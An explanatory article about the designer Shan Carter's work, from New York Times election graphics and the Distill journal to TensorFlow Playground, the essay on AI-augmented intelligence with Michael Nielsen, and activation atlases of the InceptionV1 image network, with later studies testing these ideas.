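# Shan Carter on visualizing neural networks and using AI to extend human understanding

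## Who is Shan Carter, and what was Distill meant to do?

Shan Carter is a software engineer and designer of interactive graphics who moved from newspaper journalism into research on neural networks, the learned programs behind most current AI. He made election maps and other web graphics at The New York Times. At Google, he and the researcher Chris Olah founded *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. He later worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which both build large AI models. Most of his research is in interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, and he did nearly all of it with co-authors.

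Public sources give only rough dates for these moves. Carter was working on election graphics at the Times by 2008. FlowingData, a blog about data visualization, lists a World Cup graphic he made with Kevin Quealy for The Upshot, the data section the Times opened in 2014. *Here's how a neural network works* (2016), a FlowingData post about a teaching tool he had helped build, places him at Google by 25 April 2016. A paper of 10 March 2020 gives his affiliation as OpenAI, where he was on the Clarity team, the company's interpretability group. He joined Anthropic after that.

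### 512 paths

In 2012 Carter and Mike Bostock, who created the D3 software for drawing data in web browsers, built a graphic for the Times called "512 Paths to the White House". A candidate for US president needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, which the states award. The graphic covered nine contested states, and either candidate could win each one, so there were 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes. Neither a list of all 512 nor a calculator that leaves people to click on states at random gives a reader much insight. Bostock explained in OpenNews' *The NYT's Visual Election Outcome Explorer* that they had to preserve the small details and still summarize the whole effectively.

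They settled early on a tree in which every branch splits in two at each state, one branch for each candidate, until there are 512 ends. Bostock credits Carter with the idea that made the design work, which was to end a branch as soon as a candidate has won. Suppose a candidate reaches 270 votes after the first three states. The other six can still fall in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but all 64 have the same winner, so a single "decision" node can replace them. The reader can see at once which early states settle the race and still follow any open route state by state. Carter also proposed a plain sentence describing whichever path the reader points at, and Bostock thought this sentence explained how the graphic worked.

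Carter tended to find such designs by building them. For an electoral map earlier that year, he tried a cartogram (a map that resizes places to show another quantity), a version with no geography, and two maps side by side, before the team chose to sort the states into bins. The Times graphics blog, chartsnthings, published his attempts in *Shan Carter (and an army of others) share some sketches* (2012), noting that he mostly experimented directly in code and was on record as saying "mockups are for suckers". A neural network presents the same problem as the election on a much larger scale, because it has far too many details to list and a summary that leaves them out explains very little.

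### What there is to see in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and other numbers come out, such as a score for "cat". The smallest working part is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function f:

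a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

One common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone.

A single neuron can only divide its inputs along a straight border. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat* (2025) illustrates this with a map of two territories, which one neuron can tell apart fairly well because the true border is nearly straight. Harder tasks need many neurons in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running examples with known answers through the network, working out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it.

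Training a neural network produces a working program that nobody wrote. Olah (2018) observed in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* that these networks can learn to recognize images far more accurately than any program people write directly, though researchers do not really know how a network identifies a dog as a beagle and not a retriever.

Researchers look inside a neural network by recording how its neurons respond. If a photograph makes a layer's three neurons respond with 0.2, 0 and 1.5, the layer's activation vector for that photograph is (0.2, 0, 1.5). A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. With weights (1, 0, 2), the photograph scores 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.2 along that direction. The simplest direction is a single neuron, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest.

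Directions matter because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which Carter co-wrote, describes a "polysemantic" neuron in the image network InceptionV1, one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It speculatively proposes that features, the properties of the input that a network represents, correspond to directions, which may or may not line up with individual neurons.

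Feature visualization makes a picture of what a neuron or a direction responds to. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's response, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. For some neurons in InceptionV1, the noise reliably turns into curves. Olah and colleagues treat this as causal evidence, since everything in the image is there because it made the neuron respond more strongly. But the method finds one thing that excites the neuron and can miss others, so they also look at the photographs that excite it most, which can reveal a second, unrelated trigger.

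### Learning by breaking things

TensorFlow Playground, a teaching tool from April 2016, avoids most of these difficulties by keeping the network tiny. TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser* credits Daniel Smilkov and Carter with creating the tool and acknowledges earlier demonstrations by Olah and Andrej Karpathy. The network receives only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical position of a point in a square, and in the usual exercise it learns which points are blue and which are orange.

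*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes the display's new features. Each neuron appears as a small box containing a map of the whole square, colored by how that neuron responds to each point. When the user presses play, all the maps change together as the network trains. In the first layer, each map shows a straight divide. In later layers, the maps combine these divides into bent and closed shapes.

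In one data set, one color fills the middle and the other surrounds it. No straight line separates the two, so a single neuron given only the positions x₁ and x₂ can't separate them either. The user can add a layer of several neurons and watch their straight borders join into a ring. Or the user can keep the single neuron and switch on x₁² and x₂² as extra inputs. Their sum is the squared distance from the center, so one neuron is now enough, and training only has to find the cut-off. Trying both shows the user that a layer of neurons can learn a quantity that a person might otherwise have to supply.

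Visitors can also learn from networks that fail. When the learning rate (the size of each nudge) is at its maximum, the connections grow thick, the maps turn harsh and the colors never separate. In a network with more neurons than it needs, a few early ones have nearly solved the problem and many others barely affect the answer. Smilkov and colleagues designed the controls around an old principle of interface design, that changes should be "rapid, incremental and reversible". Because changes are reversible, the page can include a promise that visitors will not break anything. The web address also records the current settings, so a teacher can send a class a particular network, whether or not it works.

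As evidence of success, they report that onlookers laughed and even gasped as a network failed to sort two interleaved spirals, and that Reddit users competed to solve the same puzzle. This shows engagement, but they did not test whether people understood neural networks any better afterwards. The display also depends on the network having only two inputs, which allows a small square to show everything a neuron does. InceptionV1 takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, so a square cannot show how its neurons respond to every possible input. A feature visualization is closer to showing the single input that activates a neuron most.

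In December 2016 Carter and colleagues at Google published an interactive article about a network that generates handwriting. FlowingData's *Handwriting with a neural network* (2016) quotes their view that machine-learning models deserve their reputation as black boxes, but that part of this reputation comes from the programming context they are used in. They found that having the model and the visualization in the same programming language made it much quicker to try out ideas. On this view, better tools can remove some of the obscurity.

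### Research debt

Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017) extends the complaint from software to whole fields of research. According to its contribution statement, Olah was the essay's main writer and Carter illustrated it, so the reasoning is best read as Olah's.

Research debt is the explaining and digesting that a field has left undone. It arises from a trade-off in which the less work a writer puts into explaining an idea, the more work every reader must do to understand it. Suppose N researchers each explain one idea and try to understand everyone else's. If an explanation takes effort a to write and b to understand, each person spends roughly a + bN. As the field grows, a stays the same but bN increases. If an extra hour of writing saves each reader one minute, it saves a total of one hour with 60 readers and 100 hours with 6,000. When there is too much to read, people specialize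 to cope, and the field fragments.

The arithmetic is sound, but it justifies the work of explaining only when there are enough readers. If ten people will read a paper, 100 hours of polishing is worthwhile only if it saves each of them ten hours. The argument is therefore strongest for ideas that a whole field needs, which were the subjects of Distill's early articles.

Olah also argues that good abstractions, notations and visualizations are "user interfaces for ideas" that help people think clearly as well as learn. Failure to explain an idea well is often a sign that one does not fully understand it. The essay offers little evidence for this beyond the remark that part of thinking is a conversation with oneself. Distill's editors (2018) gave a better example the next year in a review of the journal's progress. Gabriel Goh had written an article on momentum, a technique for speeding up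 training, and he discovered gaps in his thinking as he turned his mental picture of it into an interactive diagram. This is a single case, reported by the journal that published the article, but the person who gained was already an expert. Carter later took the idea much further in an essay with the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen.

Olah argues that plenty of people would like to distill ideas, but few researchers do, mainly because the work has no career path and is not seen as a real research contribution. He thinks perverse incentives, such as wanting one's results to look difficult, are secondary. He also warns that distilling an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it.

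### The journal

The proposed remedy was Distill, which had published informally since 2016 and launched as a journal on 20 March 2017, with Carter and Olah as founding editors and support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. In *Distill*, a launch post on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that machine learning had many journals and conferences but none dedicated to explanation, and that traditional venues could not carry interactive diagrams. Without a venue, people who made these explanations and diagrams got no academic credit. Distill was meant to give them peer review, citations, prizes and free software for making interactive articles. Nielsen (2017), who sat on its steering committee, went further in *Distill*, the announcement on Y Combinator's blog, imagining articles in which readers could alter a model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately.

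By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million unique readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, though its editors conceded that a high average is easier to reach with few papers. Some articles came with programming notebooks containing the code for their experiments, and about 3 percent of the people who viewed those articles, more than 6,000 in all, opened one.

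Distill's independence was open to question. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson counted 26 authorships in Distill. Google employees held 21 of them, and the journal's own editors held 12, including five held by Carter. Anderson found no sign that Distill existed as an organization separate from Google. The education writer Stephen Downes replied that people already took the journal seriously and that it was scholarly publishing that needed to adapt. He may be right about publishing, but his reply does not address the concern about editors publishing in their own journal. Distill partly addressed it by bringing in an outside "acting editor" whenever one of its editors had a conflict of interest.

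Distill stopped publishing because of the labor its articles required. On 2 July 2021 its editorial team (Distill, 2021) announced a one-year pause that might become indefinite, in a notice drafted by Olah and three others, not including Carter. They had founded the journal on the theory that academic standing would lead people to produce more of this work, but they no longer believed it. They now thought that liberal-minded institutions took good unconventional work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded even when a journal published it. They saw the main obstacle as the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. The 2017 essay had recognized that effort but mainly blamed a lack of support and recognition.

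The editors had been supplying much of the missing skill. They spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and prose of some early articles, as volunteers with other jobs. They then had to accept or reject articles by authors they had coached. If their help grew into co-authorship, it added to the criticism that Distill existed to promote its editors, and they held back several of their own articles to avoid that criticism. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews became as slow as an ordinary journal's. The team concluded that most authors would do better to publish such articles on their own websites.

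Distill's pause is now effectively permanent. Its front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, describes a journal that "operated 2016-2021" and is on indefinite hiatus. The editors accept no submissions, but they left the article template open source for anyone who wants to publish in the same style.

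## How could machine learning help people think in new ways?

*Research Debt* had described good notations and visualizations as interfaces for ideas. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, published in Distill in December 2017, Carter and Michael Nielsen took this idea further, asking whether trained networks could help people invent new interfaces of this kind (Carter and Nielsen, 2017). The argument is as much Carter's as Nielsen's. According to their contribution statement, they developed the ideas together in conversation, Nielsen drafted the text, and Carter built the interactive diagrams with considerable input from Nielsen.

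### Answers, or new ways of thinking

The US Army commissioned ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery firing tables. People gave such machines a problem and waited for the result. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed that people work with computers interactively, as they thought, to extend their ability to solve problems. This idea, called intelligence augmentation, influenced Alan Kay at the research laboratory Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs at Apple. Research on it often competed with artificial intelligence research for money and talent. AI researchers mostly wanted machines that could match or beat people at a task.

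Carter and Nielsen call the first use cognitive outsourcing. A person hands over an intellectual task and gets the answer, as when a Go player asks a computer for the best move. They call the second cognitive transformation, in which people gain new concepts and operations to think with. In 1637, for example, Descartes explained how to express geometry as algebra and algebra as geometry, which changed how people thought about both. In a more everyday example, an experienced Photoshop user can think of applying the clone stamp to a layer, a thought nobody could have had before the software existed.

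They proposed using AI to produce more inventions of this kind and named the field artificial intelligence augmentation. A network that can draw convincing letters or faces has learned regularities that people may never have written down. An interface might let people work with those regularities directly. They also imagined people using their improved thinking to build better AI, which would then yield better tools for thought, though they called this loop extremely speculative.

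### A tool for bolder letters

Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter contains 4,096 numbers. James Wexler used more than 50,000 fonts collected from the web to train a network that produces such an image from only 40 numbers. These 40 numbers are the letter's latent vector, and the latent space is the set of all latent vectors the network can take. Forty numbers are too few to record each pixel separately, so the network has to rely on what fonts have in common. It can also draw fonts that were not in the collection.

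To make a bolding control, the tool averages the latent vectors of some bold fonts, does the same for some non-bold fonts, and subtracts:

bolding vector = mean of bold examples − mean of non-bold examples

Such a difference is called an attribute vector, and Larsen and colleagues introduced the technique in 2016. For example, if a network had two latent numbers instead of 40, and the bold fonts averaged (3, 1) and the non-bold ones (1, 2), the bolding vector would be (2, −1). To make a font at (0, 4) somewhat bolder, the tool would add half of that vector to get (1, 3.5), and the network would draw the letter from those numbers. The real tool uses a slightly more complicated form of addition because its latent vectors must all keep the same length.

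Users can define their own qualities. For example, they can drag five to ten fonts with serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) into one box and five to ten without into another, and the tool builds a serif control from the difference. Carter and Nielsen point out that the same method can change the hair color of a face, the sarcasm of a sentence or the chemical properties of a molecule.

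The letter A shows what the network contributes. The naive way to embolden a letter is to add pixels along every edge, including the edges of the enclosed hole in the A. If the hole is six pixels across, adding three pixels on each side will close it. Professional designers usually keep it open because that makes the letter easier to read. The network learned from fonts that follow this practice, so moving toward its bold fonts keeps the hole open. The tool also lowers the bar of the A, thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, and keeps the letter's height roughly constant, all without anyone programming these rules.

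Carter and Nielsen admitted that the results were crude. Many of the network's fonts lacked the tail on the capital Q, and heavy bolding roughened the edges and wore away the serifs. They also conceded that the principle about the hole is "merely implicit in the model", which is a more important weakness. A user can move the slider, get a readable A and never notice why it is readable. That user has outsourced the job, even though the font tool is the essay's leading example of the alternative to outsourcing.

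In 2016, Zhu and colleagues built a different kind of control, using a network trained on 50,000 pictures of shoes from the retailer Zappos. The user roughly sketches part of a shoe, such as the sole. The program searches the latent space for an image that fits the sketch and is close to the current image, so the shoe changes as little as possible. Filling in the sole can make the whole shoe narrower and sleeker. Carter and Nielsen expected people who used such a tool to start thinking about shoes in terms of changes, such as adding a heel or raising the top, rather than only size and color, as most customers do.

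### Should a good interface look strange?

Carter and Nielsen argue that the best interfaces build the deepest principles of a subject into their controls, so that people absorb the principles as they learn the interface. Such an interface may look strange at first because it shows relationships its users have never seen.

Their best example comes from physics. At a workshop in 1948, Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman presented different formulations of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Schwinger used conventional algebra and won immediate acclaim, while Feynman used his new diagrams and mystified the audience. The two approaches were mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found the diagrams more powerful, and some suspected Schwinger's students of using them in secret. Carter and Nielsen conclude that designers should worry less about making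 an interface "user friendly" in the ordinary sense, because one that novices can use at once probably consists of familiar parts and will do little to change how they think.

Feynman's diagrams show that a strange notation can turn out to be powerful, but not that strange notations usually do, because the merely confusing ones have not become famous. Carter and Nielsen agree that strangeness for its own sake is useless, but they give no way to tell a deep interface from a confusing one in advance. They also report no user study, so there is no evidence that anyone thought differently about type after using the font tool. They acknowledge that helping people think in new ways is hard to measure, and propose judging it over the long term by whether artists develop remarkable new styles with these tools and whether scientists reach an understanding they could not have reached otherwise.

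### Clichés, smiles and serifs

A tool that restricts users to realistic fonts or faces might help them produce only clichés. Carter and Nielsen partly agree, since some image generators learn to imitate their training examples, and a perfect one would only imitate. But they argue that much creative work, including most font design, consists of skillfully recombining existing practices, and that these tools could become very good for it.

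It is harder to argue that machine learning can help with work like Picasso's, which establishes new principles. Carter and Nielsen note that artists such as Mario Klingemann were making interesting pictures with imperfect networks, and they suggest adding controls that deliberately move into unlikely parts of the latent space. They also describe pix2pix, a program that turns outlines of cats into pictures of cats. Given a spiral, it produces a spiral cat, which is unlike anything in its training data. A person had to think of drawing the spiral, so this is a fair example of a human and a machine producing something together. Carter and Nielsen hope that a future model trained only on earlier paintings could lead someone to discover cubism.

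Attribute vectors can also include unintended qualities. Tom White found that adding a "smile" vector in some face models also made the faces look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. Subtracting the averages removes only what the two groups have in equal measure. If women make up 60 percent of the smiling faces and 40 percent of the others, the result will partly reflect the difference between women and men. Carter and Nielsen reply that people can often correct such a bias once they know about it, but that finding biases takes careful auditing and nobody could yet be sure of finding them all. Their own theory makes this more serious, because if people absorb a tool's operations into their thinking, they may absorb its mistakes too.

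The third objection is that one fixed vector is unlikely to suit both serif and sans-serif fonts, because designers embolden them quite differently. Carter and Nielsen agreed, and suggested training another program on pairs of fonts to work out the right change for each font. They thought attribute vectors were unlikely to last and expected much better methods within a few years. But they expected people to keep using interfaces with controls for high-level qualities, whatever the underlying method.

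### What happened to the sliders

They were right about the controls and only partly right about the vectors. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) covers 51 systems, most of them from 2021 to 2025, and finds that people now control image generators mainly through written prompts and through inputs such as reference images. But some tools still have sliders, and these still add fixed directions. One of them, GANSlider, changes an image's style vector w₀ using the formula

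w₁ = w₀ + sΔw

where s is the position of the slider and Δw is a fixed direction. This is the bolding operation again, except that a statistical procedure finds the directions and nobody has to supply examples. A newer tool, SliderSpace, adds a fixed change to the network's weights.

The operation also works well outside image tools. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found directions for familiar chess themes inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Adding one of these directions to the network's activations let it solve more puzzles on that theme. Researchers have since changed the behavior of language models in a similar way.

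*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Carter and Nielsen's suspicion that one direction cannot suit every starting point. The tool divides the latent space into neighborhoods and calculates separate directions for each. On pictures of wild animals, six local directions captured more of the structure within a neighborhood than eight global ones, which supports the suspicion. But when fifteen university students tried to recreate target images with both LatentGandr and GANSlider, they came about equally close with each and needed more time and more actions with LatentGandr. They preferred LatentGandr for finding a starting point and GANSlider for fine adjustments, and with both they were often unsure what a control would change. Users are unlikely to adopt a control as a new concept if they can't tell what it does.

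### Chat and its alternatives

Language models brought back an older style of computing, in which people type a request and wait for the reply. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes this turn-by-turn conversation as a dominant way of using them. The paper summarizes a workshop on AI "tools for thought" that brought together 56 people from research and industry. Carter and Nielsen had predicted that such a community would form, though they expected it to publish in places like Distill, which stopped publishing in 2021.

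Some workshop participants also challenged the essay directly. They argued that manipulating objects on the screen could save people the effort of wording a prompt and leave them more attention for higher-level thinking, but they warned that writing is itself a form of thinking. People who have to describe what they want in a chat box may work out their intentions as they write, and dragging a slider in the font tool could remove that step.

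A chat program can serve either purpose, since it can write a student's essay or question the student about a draft. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, cites Carter and Nielsen in arguing against "answer machines", AI that recommends a decision and then defends it. He prefers tools that give people evidence for and against their own hypotheses and let them draw the conclusion. The paper does not test this proposal in an experiment. *NexusAI* (2026) describes a working system that breaks ideas into their component mechanisms for people to explore, much as the font tool breaks a font into adjustable qualities. In a study of 14 people, the system lowered mental effort compared with ordinary language-model interfaces, but outsourcing the thinking would also lower it.

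Commercial incentives may favor outsourcing. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that, in the moment, users often prefer an AI that saves effort, finishes the task quickly and makes them feel capable. Those preferences may be poor evidence of whether users' abilities are growing or shrinking.

### What people can do without the machine

Testing people without the machine is the way to tell outsourcing from transformation. Workplace figures rarely come from such tests. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a trial in which an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. The gain in output is real, but it was measured while the agents were using the assistant.

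Studies of education are more informative, because many of them end with a test taken without AI. In AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University found 52 papers with strong causal evidence in a repository of 1,686. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand material than when it produced their work, though neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of the solution. In two other studies, US college students who used chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. In one of these and in another US study, the gains remained three days to a week later.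 Several other studies of AI tutors and hints found no benefit over ordinary materials. Students often enjoyed learning with AI more, even when it didn't help them learn.

One of these studies, by Contractor and Reyes, compared different uses of the same kind of tool. College students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access to it, but lost that advantage on a later essay without it. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who chose drafting may already have differed from the rest.

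The economist David Deming is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) counted 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. The proportion of positive results was nearly the same among the 14 studies whose researchers are known to have registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that unfavorable results went unpublished. The count gives small trials the same weight as large ones. Deming still draws the same distinction as the Stanford review, and thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for students who do their own thinking first.

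These studies mostly test whether students learned what their teachers already knew. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would also learn ideas that a machine had found. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives a test that suits this goal from the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who called a machine learner "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned and measurably improve their performance.

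The second half of the AlphaZero study comes closest to such a test. Schut and colleagues searched the network for directions that represented plans, and kept those that seemed absent from human games and that another AI program could learn. They then chose chess positions to illustrate each one. Four grandmasters tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. AlphaZero recommended one pawn advance that exposed the player's own king, and a grandmaster called it "not natural".

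All four chose AlphaZero's move more often the second time. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. The study had no control group, and the second set may have been easier. It still went further than the font tool, because the researchers put something implicit in a network into a form that experts could study and then checked whether the experts could use it.

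Explaining a machine's knowledge in words has proved difficult. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who taught themselves from examples with people who also received explanations written by a language model or by experts. The participants trained on electrical circuits, then tried related problems in two other fields. The study concluded that the language model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach people a general strategy for choosing informative examples.

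Go players seem to have learned from AI without explanations of its moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues showing that human play improved after the program AlphaGo appeared, as players broke away from traditional strategies. Carter and Nielsen had described asking a computer for the best Go move as an example of outsourcing, but players who studied those moves learned to play differently themselves.

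## How does an activation atlas show what a neural network has learned?

Feature visualization can suggest what a neuron responds to, but not whether the neuron affected the network's answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined both kinds of information in one interface. The reader starts from a photograph, such as one of a puppy and a kitten, and sees a picture for each neuron that responded, along with an estimate of how much that neuron contributed to each possible label. In a companion post of the same name, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explained that hearing "neuron 538 fired a little bit" doesn't help even an expert much, but that with the interface the expert can see that a detector for floppy ears fired and made the label "Labrador retriever" more likely.

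Carter worked mainly on the design. According to the contribution note, Arvind Satyanarayan made most of the final interfaces with extensive design input and polish from Carter. Satyanarayan and Olah wrote the text, with significant input from Carter and Ian Johnson.

A layer has hundreds of detectors, and the network applies each one at many positions in the image, which is far too much to show at once. The paper therefore grouped detectors that acted together on a photograph. But each photograph needed its own groups, so anyone who wanted to know what the network could recognize in general would have had to look at photographs one at a time.

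### From a million photographs to one map

A year later, *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) presented a single map of what a layer responds to across a million photographs. Carter wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments. Johnson inspired the original idea, and Olah made essential technical contributions.

An activation atlas shows combinations of neurons that often activate together, rather than a picture for every neuron, because networks rarely use neurons in isolation. Carter and his colleagues compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal much less about English than its common words do.

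The network was InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Each layer applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of a photograph, so one photograph produces hundreds of activation vectors per layer. Each vector might contain 512 numbers. Carter and colleagues ran a million photographs through the network and kept one vector from each, chosen at random but away from the edges.

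A program called UMAP then gave every vector a position on a flat map, with similar vectors close together, though two dimensions can preserve only some of the original arrangement. The researchers laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell. If a cell held only (0.2, 0, 1.5) and (0.4, 0, 1.1), its average would be (0.3, 0, 1.3). Finally, they made a feature visualization for each average and placed it in the corresponding cell.

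These pictures required a change to the usual method. Let v be a cell's average vector, and h the vector that the picture produces while the program is adjusting it. The usual aim is to increase the dot product h·v, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. But a picture can have a high dot product and still excite many neurons that have nothing to do with v. Carter and colleagues found it helpful to maximize this instead:

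(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h||v|)ⁿ

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The formula multiplies the dot product by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and smaller otherwise. Suppose n = 1 and v = (1, 0), so the cell involves only the first of two neurons. A picture with h = (3, 4) also excites the second neuron and scores 3²/5 = 1.8. A picture with h = (3, 0) has the same dot product but scores 3²/3 = 3.

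### Which answer does each cell support?

Each cell also has a label, naming the class that it most supports. To find it, the researchers calculated an attribution for every activation vector and every class:

attribution = h · ∇ₕ(class score)

The gradient, ∇ₕ, lists how quickly the class score changes as each neuron's response increases. For example, suppose two neurons respond with 2 and 0.5. The "cabbage" score rises by 0.3 for each extra unit from the first neuron and falls by 0.4 for each extra unit from the second. The attribution to "cabbage" is then 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A cell's attribution is the average of its vectors' attributions.

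This calculation works best at the last layer before the class scores, where each score is a weighted sum. In earlier layers it is an approximation, because the layers in between can respond differently to large and small changes. The result also depends on the rest of the photograph. A patch of texture means little without its surroundings, so the labels in early layers are fairly arbitrary.

The atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, has animal heads in one corner. Below them are fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually changes to beaches and open water. Other regions contain people, lettering and fruit. Comparing layers shows how the network builds a class. The cells that support "cabbage" are vague in an early layer, look like the leaves of any plant in the middle, and show leaves curled into a ball at the end. In mixed4d, one layer after mixed4c,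 the class "fireboat" draws on separate regions of windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network appears to recognize a fireboat partly from features it also uses for other classes.

A reader can trace a path across the atlas from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but Carter and colleagues warn that they found such paths after making the flat map and don't know how the paths run through the original 512 dimensions.

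### The whale and the baseball

The atlas also exposed mistakes that nobody had been looking for. To study one class, the researchers made a smaller atlas from only the activation vectors that contributed to it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter's (2019) post on Google's research blog, described the one for "great white shark", which contained water and triangular fins, as expected, and something that looked like a baseball. Attribution linked that cell to various kinds of ball, with "baseball" ranked first.

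Carter and colleagues suspected that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should raise the shark score. When they added a small baseball, the top label changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". As they enlarged the baseball, the label eventually became "baseball".

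The atlas had led them to a surprising prediction, which was right. But the test shows only that a baseball raises the shark score. The explanation about stitching and teeth is still a guess, and pasting in a plain white ball would have been a good way to check it.

They found a different kind of mistake by comparing "frying pan" with "wok". Noodles appeared on the wok side, probably because the training photographs showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a companion post by Olah and Ludwig Schubert, reports that adding noodles to the corner of a photograph fooled the network 45 percent of the time. Some other patches succeeded up to 93 percent of the time. OpenAI was particularly interested in the noodles because they often accompany a wok but don't make a pan a wok. A network that relies on such a coincidence when judging people could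 treat them unfairly.

Schubert tested ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of the original class. About two in five photographs switched to the intended label. This rose to about half when the researchers used whichever corner and size worked best for each photograph, partly because they had several tries at each one. A patch might also change the label by covering the whale, so they compared each patch with one of random noise.

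Carter and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one network, that they found no such patches for some pairs of classes, and that some of the pictures in an atlas had no effect when pasted into a photograph. Patches that a computer designs to fool a network work far more reliably, but the team valued its own because people had thought of them by looking at the atlas.

### What the map leaves out

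An atlas can show only what is in its sample. For example, the people in the mixed4c atlas have uniform skin color, which the researchers suspected reflected the training photographs. The sample also has to be large, although 100,000 vectors were often enough.

The atlas also depends on its settings. UMAP and a similar program, t-SNE, can produce different maps from the same vectors, and a coarse grid can hide a feature by averaging it with others. If a cell contains the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), which may look like neither. The researchers tried grouping the vectors with standard clustering methods, which should avoid some of these problems, but they preferred the grid because they found its pictures easier to interpret.

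A more basic loss is that the atlas shows common combinations of neurons but no longer shows how each one is put together, so it is little help in thinking about new combinations. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) recovers some of this structure with a "Feature Attribution Atlas", which maps a layer's contributions to one feature at a time.

Atlases are also hard to compare. The program arranges each layer separately, so similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. The same happens with atlases of two slightly different networks. Carter and colleagues concluded that atlases were not yet good enough to help researchers improve a model step by step.

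### Do the pictures help people predict a network?

However well the map is arranged, it is only as informative as its pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested pictures of this kind on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant saw images that excited a detector in InceptionV1 strongly and others that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

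The ten people in the main experiment were right 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 percent of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. In a further experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners. The researchers deliberately made the test easy by choosing new photographs from the extremes of each detector's range.

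Defenders of feature visualization could reply that its advantage is showing what causes a neuron to activate. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so photographs may not show which of the two activates a neuron. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowdworkers. They showed the workers two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the neuron more.

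People who saw no examples scored 60 percent. Feature visualizations raised this to about 67 percent, and photographs did about as well. Someone who always chose the version that left the main object more visible would have scored 63 percent. Feature visualizations helped a little, but the study found no sign of their supposed advantage in showing causes.

The two-choice test that Borowski and colleagues used has a flaw: people can rule out the wrong answer by working out what the feature does not respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on two other networks by replacing the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the range, which should have left people guessing. People still scored 60.0 percent on one network and 53.6 percent on the other. This flaw may have inflated the scores in the 2020 experiment, but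 it can't account for the whole advantage of photographs. When people saw no weakly exciting images, they still scored 73 percent with a single photograph, compared with about 65 percent with a single feature visualization.

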